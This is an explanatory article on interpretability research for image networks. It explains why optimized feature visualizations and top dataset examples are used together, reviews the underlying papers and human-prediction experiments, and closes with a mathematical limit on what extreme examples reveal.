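# Using feature visualization together with dataset examples in interpretability research

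## What the 2017 article argued about optimized and dataset examples

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. With networks that process images, they often pick one part and ask which inputs make it respond. They can search a collection of real photographs for ones that produce a strong response, or have a computer synthesize an image that does, which is called feature visualization. Researchers often show the two kinds of example side by side because each can mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described how each can mislead and used one to check the other.

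### Units, activations and directions

The article's examples come from GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort photographs into categories. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, and the last layer gives a score for every category. The meaning of these scores is obvious, but the numbers from the earlier layers need interpreting.

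In this type of network, a layer applies the same set of filters at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 article, describes the result as a block of numbers with two axes for position and one for the filter. Each number is the activation of one neuron, which is how strongly that neuron responds to the image. All the numbers from one filter make up a channel. "Unit" can refer to a neuron or a channel. In a label such as "mixed4a, unit 6", "mixed4a" is the layer and "unit 6" is the channel.

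Researchers can also interpret a weighted sum of several neurons' activations as a single unit, which they call a direction. If each neuron in a layer is one axis of a space, the weights define a direction in that space, and a single neuron is the special case that points along one axis.

Both methods are ways to find an input x that makes a unit's activation, a(x), large. To find dataset examples, the researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network and sorts the images by a(x). To make an optimized example, the researcher starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would change a(x), shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

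Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this second procedure, which they called activation maximization, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They first thought of collecting the real inputs that activate a unit most, but then noticed that this restricted them "needlessly" to inputs in the dataset.

### What photographs leave open

Erhan and colleagues also had a more practical complaint about top dataset examples. A researcher has to decide how many to keep and then work out what they have in common. Only part of each image may contribute to the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

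The 2017 article framed this complaint as a problem of separating cause from correlation. If a unit's top dataset examples are pictures of baseballs, the unit may be responding to the ball, its stitching or something in the surroundings. More pictures of baseballs won't show which, because the same things tend to appear together in those too. The article's first example is mixed4a unit 6, whose dataset examples suggest baseballs and whose optimized image suggests stripes. The caption reads "Baseball—or stripes?" Three more pairs from the same layer follow: animal faces or snouts (unit 240), clouds or fluffiness (unit 453), and buildings or sky (unit 492).

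Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) explained in *Zoom In* why a synthetic image is better evidence here. Whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. The starting noise contains no balls or grass, and the procedure doesn't add a ball if stripes alone raise the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

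The four pairs illustrate the causal claim more than they test it. Their captions are questions, and the article contains no experiment to answer them, such as showing the network stripes without a ball. Later researchers tested the claim and found it weaker than this passage suggests.

An optimized image can also support the obvious reading of a neuron's dataset examples. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah discussed a neuron whose dataset examples are dog heads and asked how anyone could know that it was not a detector of snouts, or of some fur texture found only on heads. The optimized image has snout, eyes and fur arranged in a global structure. This makes the narrower alternatives less likely and favours "dog head", the description most people would have given from the photographs.

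Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's second reason for using optimization was that it is more flexible than a fixed dataset. With optimization, a researcher can ask how a given image would have to change for one more neuron to become active, or watch how a unit's optimized image changes during training.

### What one optimized image leaves out

Dataset search covers the whole activation range, from inputs that don't activate a unit to those that activate it most. Optimization generally gives one extremely positive example, or one extremely negative example if the researcher minimizes the activation instead. For mixed4a unit 492, the "buildings or sky" unit, the 2017 article shows photographs from four levels (minimum, slightly negative, slightly positive, maximum) with an optimized image at either end, so only the photographs illustrate the middle of the range.

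A single optimized image can also be genuine and still show only one facet of what a unit responds to. A network that recognizes dogs, for example, has to accept both a close-up of a face and a side view of the whole animal, which look quite different. The article's clearest case is mixed5a unit 9, for which ordinary optimization produces one image. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a term to the objective that favors differences among several images, several types of ball appeared. They conceded that their images did not separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls as clearly as one might want, and that the added term can introduce unrelated artifacts such as eyes.

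Earlier results had made this problem look smaller. Erhan and colleagues ran the optimization from nine random starting points per unit and were surprised to get mostly the same pattern. If that held in general, one optimized image would show much of what a unit responds to, but their networks were small and had learned from handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) objected that the single best input gives no information about a unit's invariances, meaning the changes to an input that leave the response intact. They showed patterns from the training set instead. Their objection applies to cases like the ball unit.

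Dataset examples can also miss a facet if the researcher looks only at the top few. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) described a channel whose nine strongest training images all show dog faces. On a test image, the channel also responded to the flowers on a blanket. Flowers are partly visible in the channel's optimized images but absent from the top nine photographs, so here the photographs had less variety than the optimized images. The variety that the 2017 article credits to dataset examples therefore comes from searching widely and at several levels of activation.

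Mixed4e unit 55 is harder to describe than a unit that responds to different kinds of balls, because it responds to unrelated things. With the same reward for differences between images, optimization produced cats, foxes and cars, and the 2017 article describes the unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues later listed cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs, and called such units polysemantic. They also argued that no subtle resemblance between cats and cars explains the response, since the optimized images contain recognizable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts and nothing halfway between them. Anyone who saw only one optimized image of a cat would describe this unit wrongly, and nothing in the image would reveal the mistake.

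Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret, so they also considered directions. They found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single neurons did. They admitted to having "almost no clue" about how to choose good directions. Both methods of finding examples work for any direction, so the argument about their weaknesses also applies to directions.

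### The spectrum of regularization

A more basic problem is that optimized examples made without constraints are hardly images of anything. They are mostly high-frequency noise, fine patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, yet the network responds strongly to them. The 2017 article only partly explains this noise. Some layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, the quantity the procedure uses to decide how to change each pixel. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them.

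This complicates the argument about causes. The noise does cause the activation, but it never appears in photographs, so knowing about it is little help in understanding what the network does with them.

The remedy is regularization. Yosinski and colleagues maximize a(x) − R(x), where R(x) penalizes images with unwanted properties, such as extreme pixel values. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged the known methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the image. The spectrum runs from no constraint to dataset search, which they treated as the strictest constraint possible because it allows only real photographs. Their timeline places Erhan and colleagues near the unconstrained end because they had the core idea but used minimal regularization. A 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues had work at both ends, since it described adversarial examples and also visualized units with dataset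 examples.

Three families of method lie in between. Frequency penalization blurs the image at each step or penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes noise but also discourages real edges, which are high-frequency too. Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that a pattern survives only if the unit still responds after small changes. A learned prior is a second model trained on real images, and the optimization favours images that this model rates as likely or can generate. Learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but nobody can be sure what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

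The article describes a tradeoff in how strongly to regularize. Weak regularization "avoids misleading correlations, but is less connected to real use", while strong regularization gives more realistic examples but risks bringing the correlations back. For the baseball unit, a prior that has learned from photographs that this kind of stitching appears on balls could well fill in a ball around the stripes, and the researcher still wouldn't know whether the unit detects baseballs or only stripes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives this as the reason for checking GoogLeNet's neurons without a generative prior, so that the content of each image would be causally linked to the neuron's firing. Most images in the 2017 article also use no learned prior and rely instead on random transformations and an image encoding that damps high frequencies.

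*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that current methods still often produce unrecognizable images full of repetitive patterns and artifacts. Its own method steers the optimization with statistics taken from the features of real images. This moves it towards the dataset end of the 2017 spectrum, and it presumably carries some of the same risk.

If every gain in realism reduces causal clarity, no single setting can provide both, so it makes sense to compare an optimized example with a dataset example. This seems to be the best argument for using the two together. It follows from the spectrum in the 2017 article, but the article never quite states it.

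### Where the rule to combine them comes from

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", the sentence that later papers quote. They expected the method to be useful together with "additional tools", which they did not list at that point. Elsewhere in the article, they studied a unit that looked like a detector of dog heads. They used varied optimized images to form the hypothesis that it responds to fur, then checked that hypothesis against dataset examples. They did not state a general rule that researchers should always show both kinds of example.

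In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues presented software that displays optimized images next to the top nine training images for the same channel. They argued that such complementary views promote more understanding "than any single method on its own".

The two follow-up articles also lean toward using optimized images and dataset examples together, but neither makes it a rule. In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used optimized images alone as icons for neurons, "to avoid spurious correlation", and added that other methods would also work. Where it discusses whether the icons can be trusted, it reports an inspection of the spectrum of dataset examples that make a neuron fire, along with optimized images made to differ from each other. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that combining the two methods is "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron does. Feature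 visualization establishes a causal link, while dataset examples test how the neuron behaves in practice and whether it also reacts to a second type of stimulus. These are only two of the seven lines of evidence they offer for curve detectors, their best-studied units, and they acknowledge that all seven together might miss some rare secondary stimulus.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a critical study of how reliable feature visualization is, recommends "always combining visualizations with additional methods including dataset samples". It describes this as consistent with the recommendation in the 2018 and 2020 articles. That is a fair reading of the spirit of those articles, but neither goes as far as "always". Geirhos and colleagues also warn that even the combination may be unreliable, because someone can manipulate a network so that different natural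 images become a unit's top examples.

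## How to examine a unit in an image model with both

One of the examples in *Feature Visualization*, unit 143 in layer mixed4a, covers every stage of the method, though the paper never sets the method out as a procedure. The researcher makes an optimized example, makes several more that differ from it, and writes down what the unit seems to respond to. The researcher then checks that hypothesis against photographs from the whole activation range and explains whatever doesn't fit.

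### Making an optimized example

The researcher first chooses whether to maximize one neuron, which responds to one patch of the image, or a whole channel. Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from maximizing a channel. This rewards a pattern wherever it appears, so the pattern often repeats across the image.

The image starts as noise, and the Adam optimizer changes it over 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a common form of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number it adjusts. A long run helps because what the unit detects emerges slowly. Even careful tuning of the learning rate does not remove the high-frequency noise, so the other settings have to remove it.

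One way to reduce noise is to have the optimizer adjust the strengths of the image's Fourier components, the waves that add up to the image, instead of its pixels. Photographs have much more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, and in "Feature Visualization," Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert rescale the waves to even this out. A step of a given size then changes coarse structure more than fine detail, which slows the growth of noise. They also measured how red, green and blue rise and fall together in the training set, and gave the optimizer three color coordinates without that correlation. None of this changes which image would score highest, but it may change which of many good images the optimizer reaches. They leave open whether that counts as regularization.

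The remaining settings are random transformations. At each step, the procedure pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. The padding prevents artifacts at the edges, and the other transformations suppress noise that doesn't survive small changes.

Later work suggests that giving the optimizer less freedom also helps. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a network that predicts brain activity from a video model's activations. They optimized still images to maximize the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. A color image has three times as many values to optimize as a grayscale one. The extra values added fine texture over the face but left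 the predicted response almost the same (0.343 against 0.339).

Bladon and Bent ran the optimization from five random starts per region and found that the image with the highest activation was not always the most recognizable. They recommend picking a representative image by eye. That is reasonable for illustrating a result but risky for testing one, because the most recognizable image is the one closest to what the researcher expected. In their own figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their method had produced. Showing the image from every start, without replacements, avoids this problem.

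The researcher should also record how strongly the finished image activates the unit. An optimized image should activate it more than any photograph does, and Bladon and Bent's face image produced about four times the predicted response of a real portrait. But when Görgün and colleagues tested 90 units in the inner layers of ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier, images from their implementation of the 2017 method activated the units less, on average, than the 50 strongest real images did. When this happens, the optimization has not found what the unit responds to most, and its image is weak evidence.

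For unit 143, ordinary optimization produces an image with two eyes and edges that curve only downward. Someone who saw only this image might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

### Making several that differ

To get varied images, the researcher optimizes several at once and adds a diversity term to the objective. *Feature Visualization* bases this term on style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each image p, the researcher computes a Gram matrix G(p), which has one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

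G(p)ᵢⱼ = Σ over all positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term compares these matrices across images:

C = − Σₚ Σ_(q≠p) [G(p) · G(q)] / [‖G(p)‖ ‖G(q)‖]

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. It equals 1 when two images contain the same patterns in the same proportions and falls as the images become more different. Because of the minus sign, maximizing C together with the unit's activation favors images that differ from each other but each still activate the unit.

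The Gram matrix sums over positions, so it records which patterns occur together but not where they are. The diversity term therefore rewards new textures and parts more than new arrangements of the same parts. It also rewards differences that don't affect the unit's activation, which would explain the stray eyes and unnatural mixtures that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noticed. This makes something that appears in only one of the varied images poor evidence that the unit responds to it. But if something is missing from an image that still activates the unit strongly, it isn't necessary for strong activation.

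This happened with unit 143. Some of the varied images have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upward, so the unit can activate without eyes or the outline of the top of a head. The images all have the texture of fur.

The researcher can also use real data to find different facets. The 2017 article describes two earlier methods. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues started the optimization from varied photographs instead of noise. Wei and colleagues grouped the activations from the training set and optimized an image for the center of each group. Grouping separates facets more naturally than the diversity term does, but it may be less useful for predicting what the network will do with different data.

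### Checking a hypothesis against photographs

Before looking at photographs, the researcher should write down the hypothesis in a form the photographs could contradict. If unit 143 detects the tops of dogs' heads, a dog's flank should activate it weakly. If it detects fur texture, a flank should activate it strongly, as should anything else with that texture, animal or not.

The photographs broadly confirmed the second hypothesis. The most informative one shows a spoon whose texture and color are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Someone who thought the unit detected dog heads would not have predicted that. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the color matters, but recoloring it and measuring the activation again would.

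For inner units, searching patches is easier than searching whole images because a patch leaves less doubt about which part of the image activated the unit. Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches, rank the patches by activation and keep at most one from each image, so that a single image can't fill the list.

The search should also cover the activation range. Olah and colleagues did this for their curve detectors and found that moderate activations generally came from imperfect curves or curves at a slightly wrong angle. The same group later looked more closely at one of these detectors, unit 379 in layer mixed3b, which fires in about 11 percent of cases. Its strong activations are exponentially rarer than its weak ones. Because a random sample would contain almost no strong activations and a list of top examples would contain only strong ones, the researchers divided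 the range into bands and sampled from each. Activations near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

One of the researchers also labelled more than 800 of these images by hand without seeing the activations. The labels separated cleanly by activation level, although the researcher had labelled many images that activated the unit "unrelated". When the team traced which parts of those images had caused the response, they found faint curves in many of them that the labeller had missed. A photograph that seems to contradict the hypothesis therefore deserves a second look before the researcher rejects the hypothesis.

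### Reading a disagreement

When optimized images and photographs still don't match, there are several possible explanations, and each calls for a different test.

| What the comparison shows | What it may mean | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An object fills the top photographs but is missing from the optimized images | The object only tends to appear alongside the cause | Show the network the suspected cause without the object, then the object without the cause |
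| Some strongly activating photographs resemble none of the optimized images | The optimization missed a facet | Start the optimization from one of those photographs |
| The examples fall into groups with nothing in common | The unit is polysemantic | Look for inputs halfway between the groups, and trace which earlier units feed each one |
| Something recurs in the optimized images but in no photograph | It is an artifact, or a real cause that the dataset lacks | Repeat without the diversity term, then add the element to photographs and measure the activation |

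If adding the element in the last test leaves the activation unchanged, the element was an artifact. If the activation rises, the unit does respond to the element, but adversarial noise would also raise it, so the result may show little about how the network handles ordinary photographs.

Examples alone often can't distinguish a missed facet from a polysemantic unit, because either can produce two groups of pictures. The network's weights can help. Olah and colleagues traced a dog-head unit back through mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other before a later unit combines them, so its two groups are clearly facets of one thing. They also found a unit in mixed4c that detects only cars, whose output the next layer spreads over several units that mainly detect dogs. Those units are polysemantic because they respond to two unrelated things.

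If a unit is polysemantic, the researcher can visualize each of its meanings separately. Görgün and colleagues sort patches into clusters and make an optimized image for each cluster. For channel 485 of ResNet50, one cluster contained burritos and another contained the bodies of dogs.

Agreement between the two kinds of example can also be informative, especially if it contradicts what the researcher expected. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied directions meant to represent concepts. To find a "car" direction, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish ResNet50's activations for images with cars from those for images without them. The top photographs for this direction were street scenes with roads and buildings, and the optimized images also contained roads, along with vegetation. The roads in the photographs alone could have been a coincidence,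 but they also appeared in the optimized images, which were made from noise, so the direction itself probably responds to roads.

They confirmed the problem by training a second classifier on the first one's false positives, which were images that lacked the concept but had been classified as containing it. Across 148 concepts, these second classifiers still recognized the right concept 74 percent of the time, against 81 percent for the originals, although they had been trained without a single example of it. When the researchers removed the part of the car direction that it shared with the second classifier's direction, the road and vegetation in the optimized image became much fainter.

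Both kinds of example can miss the same thing. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also mapped how much each part of a photograph contributed to the response. For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the image, perhaps as a clue that the photograph was taken outdoors. The other visualizations did not easily reveal this. Such maps take little effort to make and are worth adding even when the examples agree.

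### How image-model researchers took up the practice

After 2017, researchers began to use real data to choose what to visualize as well as to check the result. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran one million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one position in each. It arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and optimized an image for the average activation in each cell. This partly answered the question of which directions to study, since every direction in the atlas comes from activations that real images produced. However, the atlas can show only what the sampled photographs activated.

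The 2020 work on curve detectors used feature visualization and dataset examples alongside several other methods. Olah and colleagues drew artificial curves at chosen angles and curvatures, which the dataset could not supply systematically. They rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the next began. They also worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the weights and wrote new weights by hand that largely reproduced the original behavior. For more abstract units, they found artificial examples much harder to make (a dog's head needs a 3D model), but tracing the weights was still fairly easy.

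Also in 2020, feature visualization failed on a network that had learned to play the video game CoinRun. Beyond the first layer, optimization produced only featureless clouds of color. Changing the transformations, penalizing extreme colors and trying other objectives made no noticeable difference. The method likely failed because the game requires little visual skill, so the network can rely on small arrangements of pixels that work on game screens but behave unpredictably on other images. The researchers used dataset examples instead, which revealed directions for coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

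Without optimized images, they needed another way to test causes, so they edited the network to remove the buzzsaw direction. The share of levels the network lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. The top examples could still be misleading. For one direction, they all contained buzzsaws, but the network often used that direction for platforms without buzzsaws.

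### Optimized examples that borrow from real data

Newer methods produce more natural images by using more information from photographs, which can make those images less useful as a check on the photographs.

The problem is clearest with VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues. For an inner unit, it takes the 50 patches that activate the unit most and adjusts the optimized image until its activations in several layers match the distribution of the patches' activations. It gives more weight to activations that contributed to the unit's response, which should keep out some of the background. Still, the patches are the unit's top dataset examples, so if a researcher compares the finished image with them, the two are likely to agree whatever the unit detects.

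Görgün and colleagues added photographs from other categories to the reference set for class units, the outputs that score each category. With clean references, CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, recognized the intended category in 67 percent of the optimized images. With 20 wrong photographs added, this fell to 47 percent. ResNet50, the network under study, classified more than 99 percent of the images correctly in both cases, so its response showed almost no sign that the references had changed what the images looked like.

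Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. At each step, they nudge the picture towards a higher activation. The aim is to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how likely image x is among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets how much the activation counts. Of all the distributions that reach a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. A researcher can also lower β to get moderately activating images, which ordinary optimization doesn't provide.

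This method doesn't use the unit's top examples, so it is less circular than VITAL. But a diffusion model is a learned prior, and Bladon and Bent avoided such priors because a face in the result might come from the generator. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may favor natural-looking explanations and miss evidence the model relies on that doesn't look natural. They tested the method on 100 SAE features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many rarely active components. Four human raters gave their images an average of 2.92 out of 4 for clarity, against 1.92 for an earlier optimization method. Those scores measure whether people saw a clear shared concept, not whether it was the right one.

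No optimized example is completely independent of real data. Even the 2017 settings use color correlations from the training set. But reference photographs or a diffusion model can add a ball around a patch of stripes, which color correlations alone can't do. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one image made without a learned prior or reference photographs to study what causes the activation, and to use the more natural images to help people recognize it. If the natural-looking image contains an object that the plainer one lacks, the researcher should test whether the unit responds to that object before including it in the unit's description.

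## What experiments and theory say about the two kinds of example

If examples help someone understand a unit, that person should be able to predict how the unit responds to images they haven't seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses this idea to measure how useful an explanation is:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

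The main experiments on optimized examples and photographs predate the survey. Two of them included a condition with no examples, so the same subtraction works for their results.

### Predicting which photograph activates a unit more

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment of this kind on a network's inner units, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each trial required a participant to pick which of two photographs strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1. The other photograph activates it very weakly, and guessing would be right half the time. Beside the two photographs were nine reference images that strongly activate the same channel and nine that weakly activate it. These reference images were either optimized examples made with the 2017 method or other photographs.

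The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 percent of the time with optimized examples and 92 percent with photographs. Without either, they were close to chance, so optimized examples raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points and photographs by roughly 40. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage of photographs surprised the researchers, who had included them as a simple baseline for optimized examples to beat.

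A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, with scores of 72 percent for feature visualizations and 91 percent for photographs. Participants still scored higher with photographs when they saw only one strongly activating reference image (about 73 percent against 65). People with experience of this type of network did no better than people without it, and units that someone had picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from inexperienced participants or an unlucky choice of units.

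Borowski and colleagues raised the objection to their own experiment that photographic references have an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. They replied that natural inputs are the right test because the aim is to explain how units behave on them.

That is a good reply if the goal is to predict responses to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't settle what causes them. Suppose this task included the unit from the 2017 article that responds to either baseballs or stripes. A person who thought the unit detected baseballs would usually choose the same photograph as a person who thought it detected stripes, because a baseball has both the shape and the stitching. Both would score well, so their scores wouldn't show which of them was right.

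Later work supports this concern. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares how images look. For each test photograph, the program subtracts its similarity to the weakly activating references from its similarity to the strongly activating ones. It then chooses the photograph with the higher result. With photographs as references, the program's scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82.

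The program has no information about which part of a photograph caused the activation. People doing the task may still reason about causes, but matching images by appearance is evidently enough to do well. Photographs are better suited to this matching because they look more like other photographs than optimized images do.

Photographs are also more helpful than optimized images for networks other than InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs helped more for every network they tested with both kinds of example. They made no optimized images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted method. One of the nine networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial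 examples, which should make its optimized images less noisy. These images helped people more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped much more.

None of these experiments showed participants both kinds of example together. Borowski and colleagues suggested that the combination might help more than either kind alone, but left testing this for later work.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

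Comments from reviewers and audiences on the first study led to an experiment more directly about causes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly activate a unit and made two copies of each. In one copy, they placed a plain 90-by-90-pixel square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

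To do this reliably, a person has to know which part of the photograph activates the unit. If optimized examples separate causes from correlations, as the 2017 article claimed, they should be especially helpful here.

There were five conditions, each with 50 online participants, and each participant took part in only one. The reference images were:

- nine optimized examples
- the nine top photographs
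- a mixture of five top photographs and four optimized examples
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- none at all

The researchers included the mixture because people often look at both kinds together. They thought it might combine the precision of optimized images with the familiarity of photographs.

Participants were right 60 percent of the time without examples and 67 percent of the time with optimized examples (68 in the paper's abstract). With the other three kinds of example, they were right 66 to 67 percent of the time. Only the condition without examples differed significantly from the rest, so examples of any kind added about seven points.

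Simple rules that use no references did almost as well. One rule is to choose the copy that leaves more of the photograph's main object visible. Another is to choose the copy whose square hides an area with less variation in color. Each was right about 63 percent of the time.

The results show no sign that optimized examples give people a better causal understanding than photographs do, but the task may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest difference. Two of the researchers, who knew exactly how the task worked, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Partly blurring the photographs to show the important patch gave no extra help. A square of fixed size can also be a poor fit for the part of the image that causes the activation, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. With margins of error of 3 to 5 points, the experiment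 could easily have missed a small benefit from one kind of example or from the mixture.

The experiment also measured how much information people got from the images, which may be less than the images contain. Participants who saw only optimized examples agreed relatively little on their choices. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because they are used to seeing them.

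The mixed condition directly tests showing both kinds of example, but it doesn't test forming a hypothesis from one kind and checking it on the other. Participants saw all nine references at once, typically answered within ten seconds, and were not asked to write down what the unit might respond to or to look for a photograph that would prove them wrong. All the references came from the top of the activation range. Because the total stayed at nine, each optimized image replaced a photograph, so the experiment doesn't show what optimized images would add to a full set of photographs.

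A closer test of using both kinds of example together would have some people form a hypothesis about a unit from optimized images, then revise it using photographs from the unit's whole activation range. Others would spend the same time on only one kind. Everyone would then predict the unit's response to new images.

The 2021 result may also depend on how the optimized images were made, and better images might change it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a version of the covering task with 174 online participants and units from the output layers of three networks. It compared several visualization methods, including the 2017 method and a newer one called MACO, and found that accuracy depended on the method.

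Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge images from VITAL and from older methods. People rated VITAL's images higher, and the descriptions they wrote of its class images were closer to the correct class names. For inner units, participants rated how well the optimized images matched the unit's top photographs. VITAL uses those photographs to make its images, so a close match doesn't show that people could predict the unit's behavior. Both studies compared ways of making optimized images, so they don't overturn the earlier results on photographs.

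### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

People might do worse with optimized images just because the images look strange, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a difference inside the network. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same internal units as photographs of cats.

They tested this on output units of InceptionV1, because each of these units is known to recognize one class. They chose ten classes at random and made ten optimized images for each. At every layer, they measured how similarly two images activated the network, using a rank correlation of the activations. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the usual similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the usual similarity between photographs of different classes.

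The optimized images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that an optimized image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity increased only in the last third. The optimized images apparently reach a high class score by a largely different route through the network than photographs do.

Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since an image can have unusual colors or textures and still show a cat. But the low similarity continued into the middle layers, where one would expect optimized and real images of cats to have more in common.

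A reviewer asked whether this happened just because optimized images are unlike anything in the training data. To find out, Geirhos and colleagues measured the similarity between photographs in two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets were much more similar to each other than optimized images were to ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't fully explain the result.

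Where things appear in the image may explain some of it, because the comparison includes every channel at every position. An image with the right parts in unusual places, or with one pattern repeated across the frame, would score as somewhat less similar.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images. They have good evidence for the output units of one network, but they did not run the check on inner units, which researchers more often want to understand. They also suggest that people may do better with photographs because networks process photographs and visualizations differently. That is possible, but Borowski and colleagues tested inner units, so the two results are about different parts of the network.

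Photographs pass this check almost automatically because the network processes them like other photographs, but that doesn't make them good explanations. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. If a unit responds only to grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass would pass, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. The check can reveal that the network processes an optimized image abnormally, but it can't reveal a misleading correlation.

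### What the extremes leave open

Even a perfect optimization method would have a more basic limitation, because it finds only the images that activate a unit most or least. Geirhos and colleagues studied this limitation mathematically by treating a unit as a function f that turns an image x into an activation between 0 and 1. They assumed that a researcher knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. They then asked how well the researcher could predict f(x) for any other image.

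One safe strategy is to guess halfway between the highest and lowest activation every time. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee anything better. For any unit f and any way of making predictions, there is another possible unit f′ with the same extreme images and the same extreme activations, for which

largest prediction error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

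This remains true if the researcher knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or if the unit's activation never falls as the inputs increase. In these cases, the researcher can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A full guarantee is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

The proof uses functions made of straight segments, but two smooth curves, x²⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)²⁰, show the same problem when the input is a single number x between 0 and 1. The first stays near 0 for most of the range and rises steeply at the end, while the second rises steeply at the start and then stays near 1.

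| | x²⁰ | 1 − (1 − x)²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest activation | 0, at x = 0 | 0, at x = 0 |
| Highest activation | 1, at x = 1 | 1, at x = 1 |
| Activation at x = 0.5 | about 0.000001 | about 0.999999 |
| Top five inputs, if the dataset is 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1 | 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 |
| Input with an activation of 0.5 | about 0.966 | about 0.034 |

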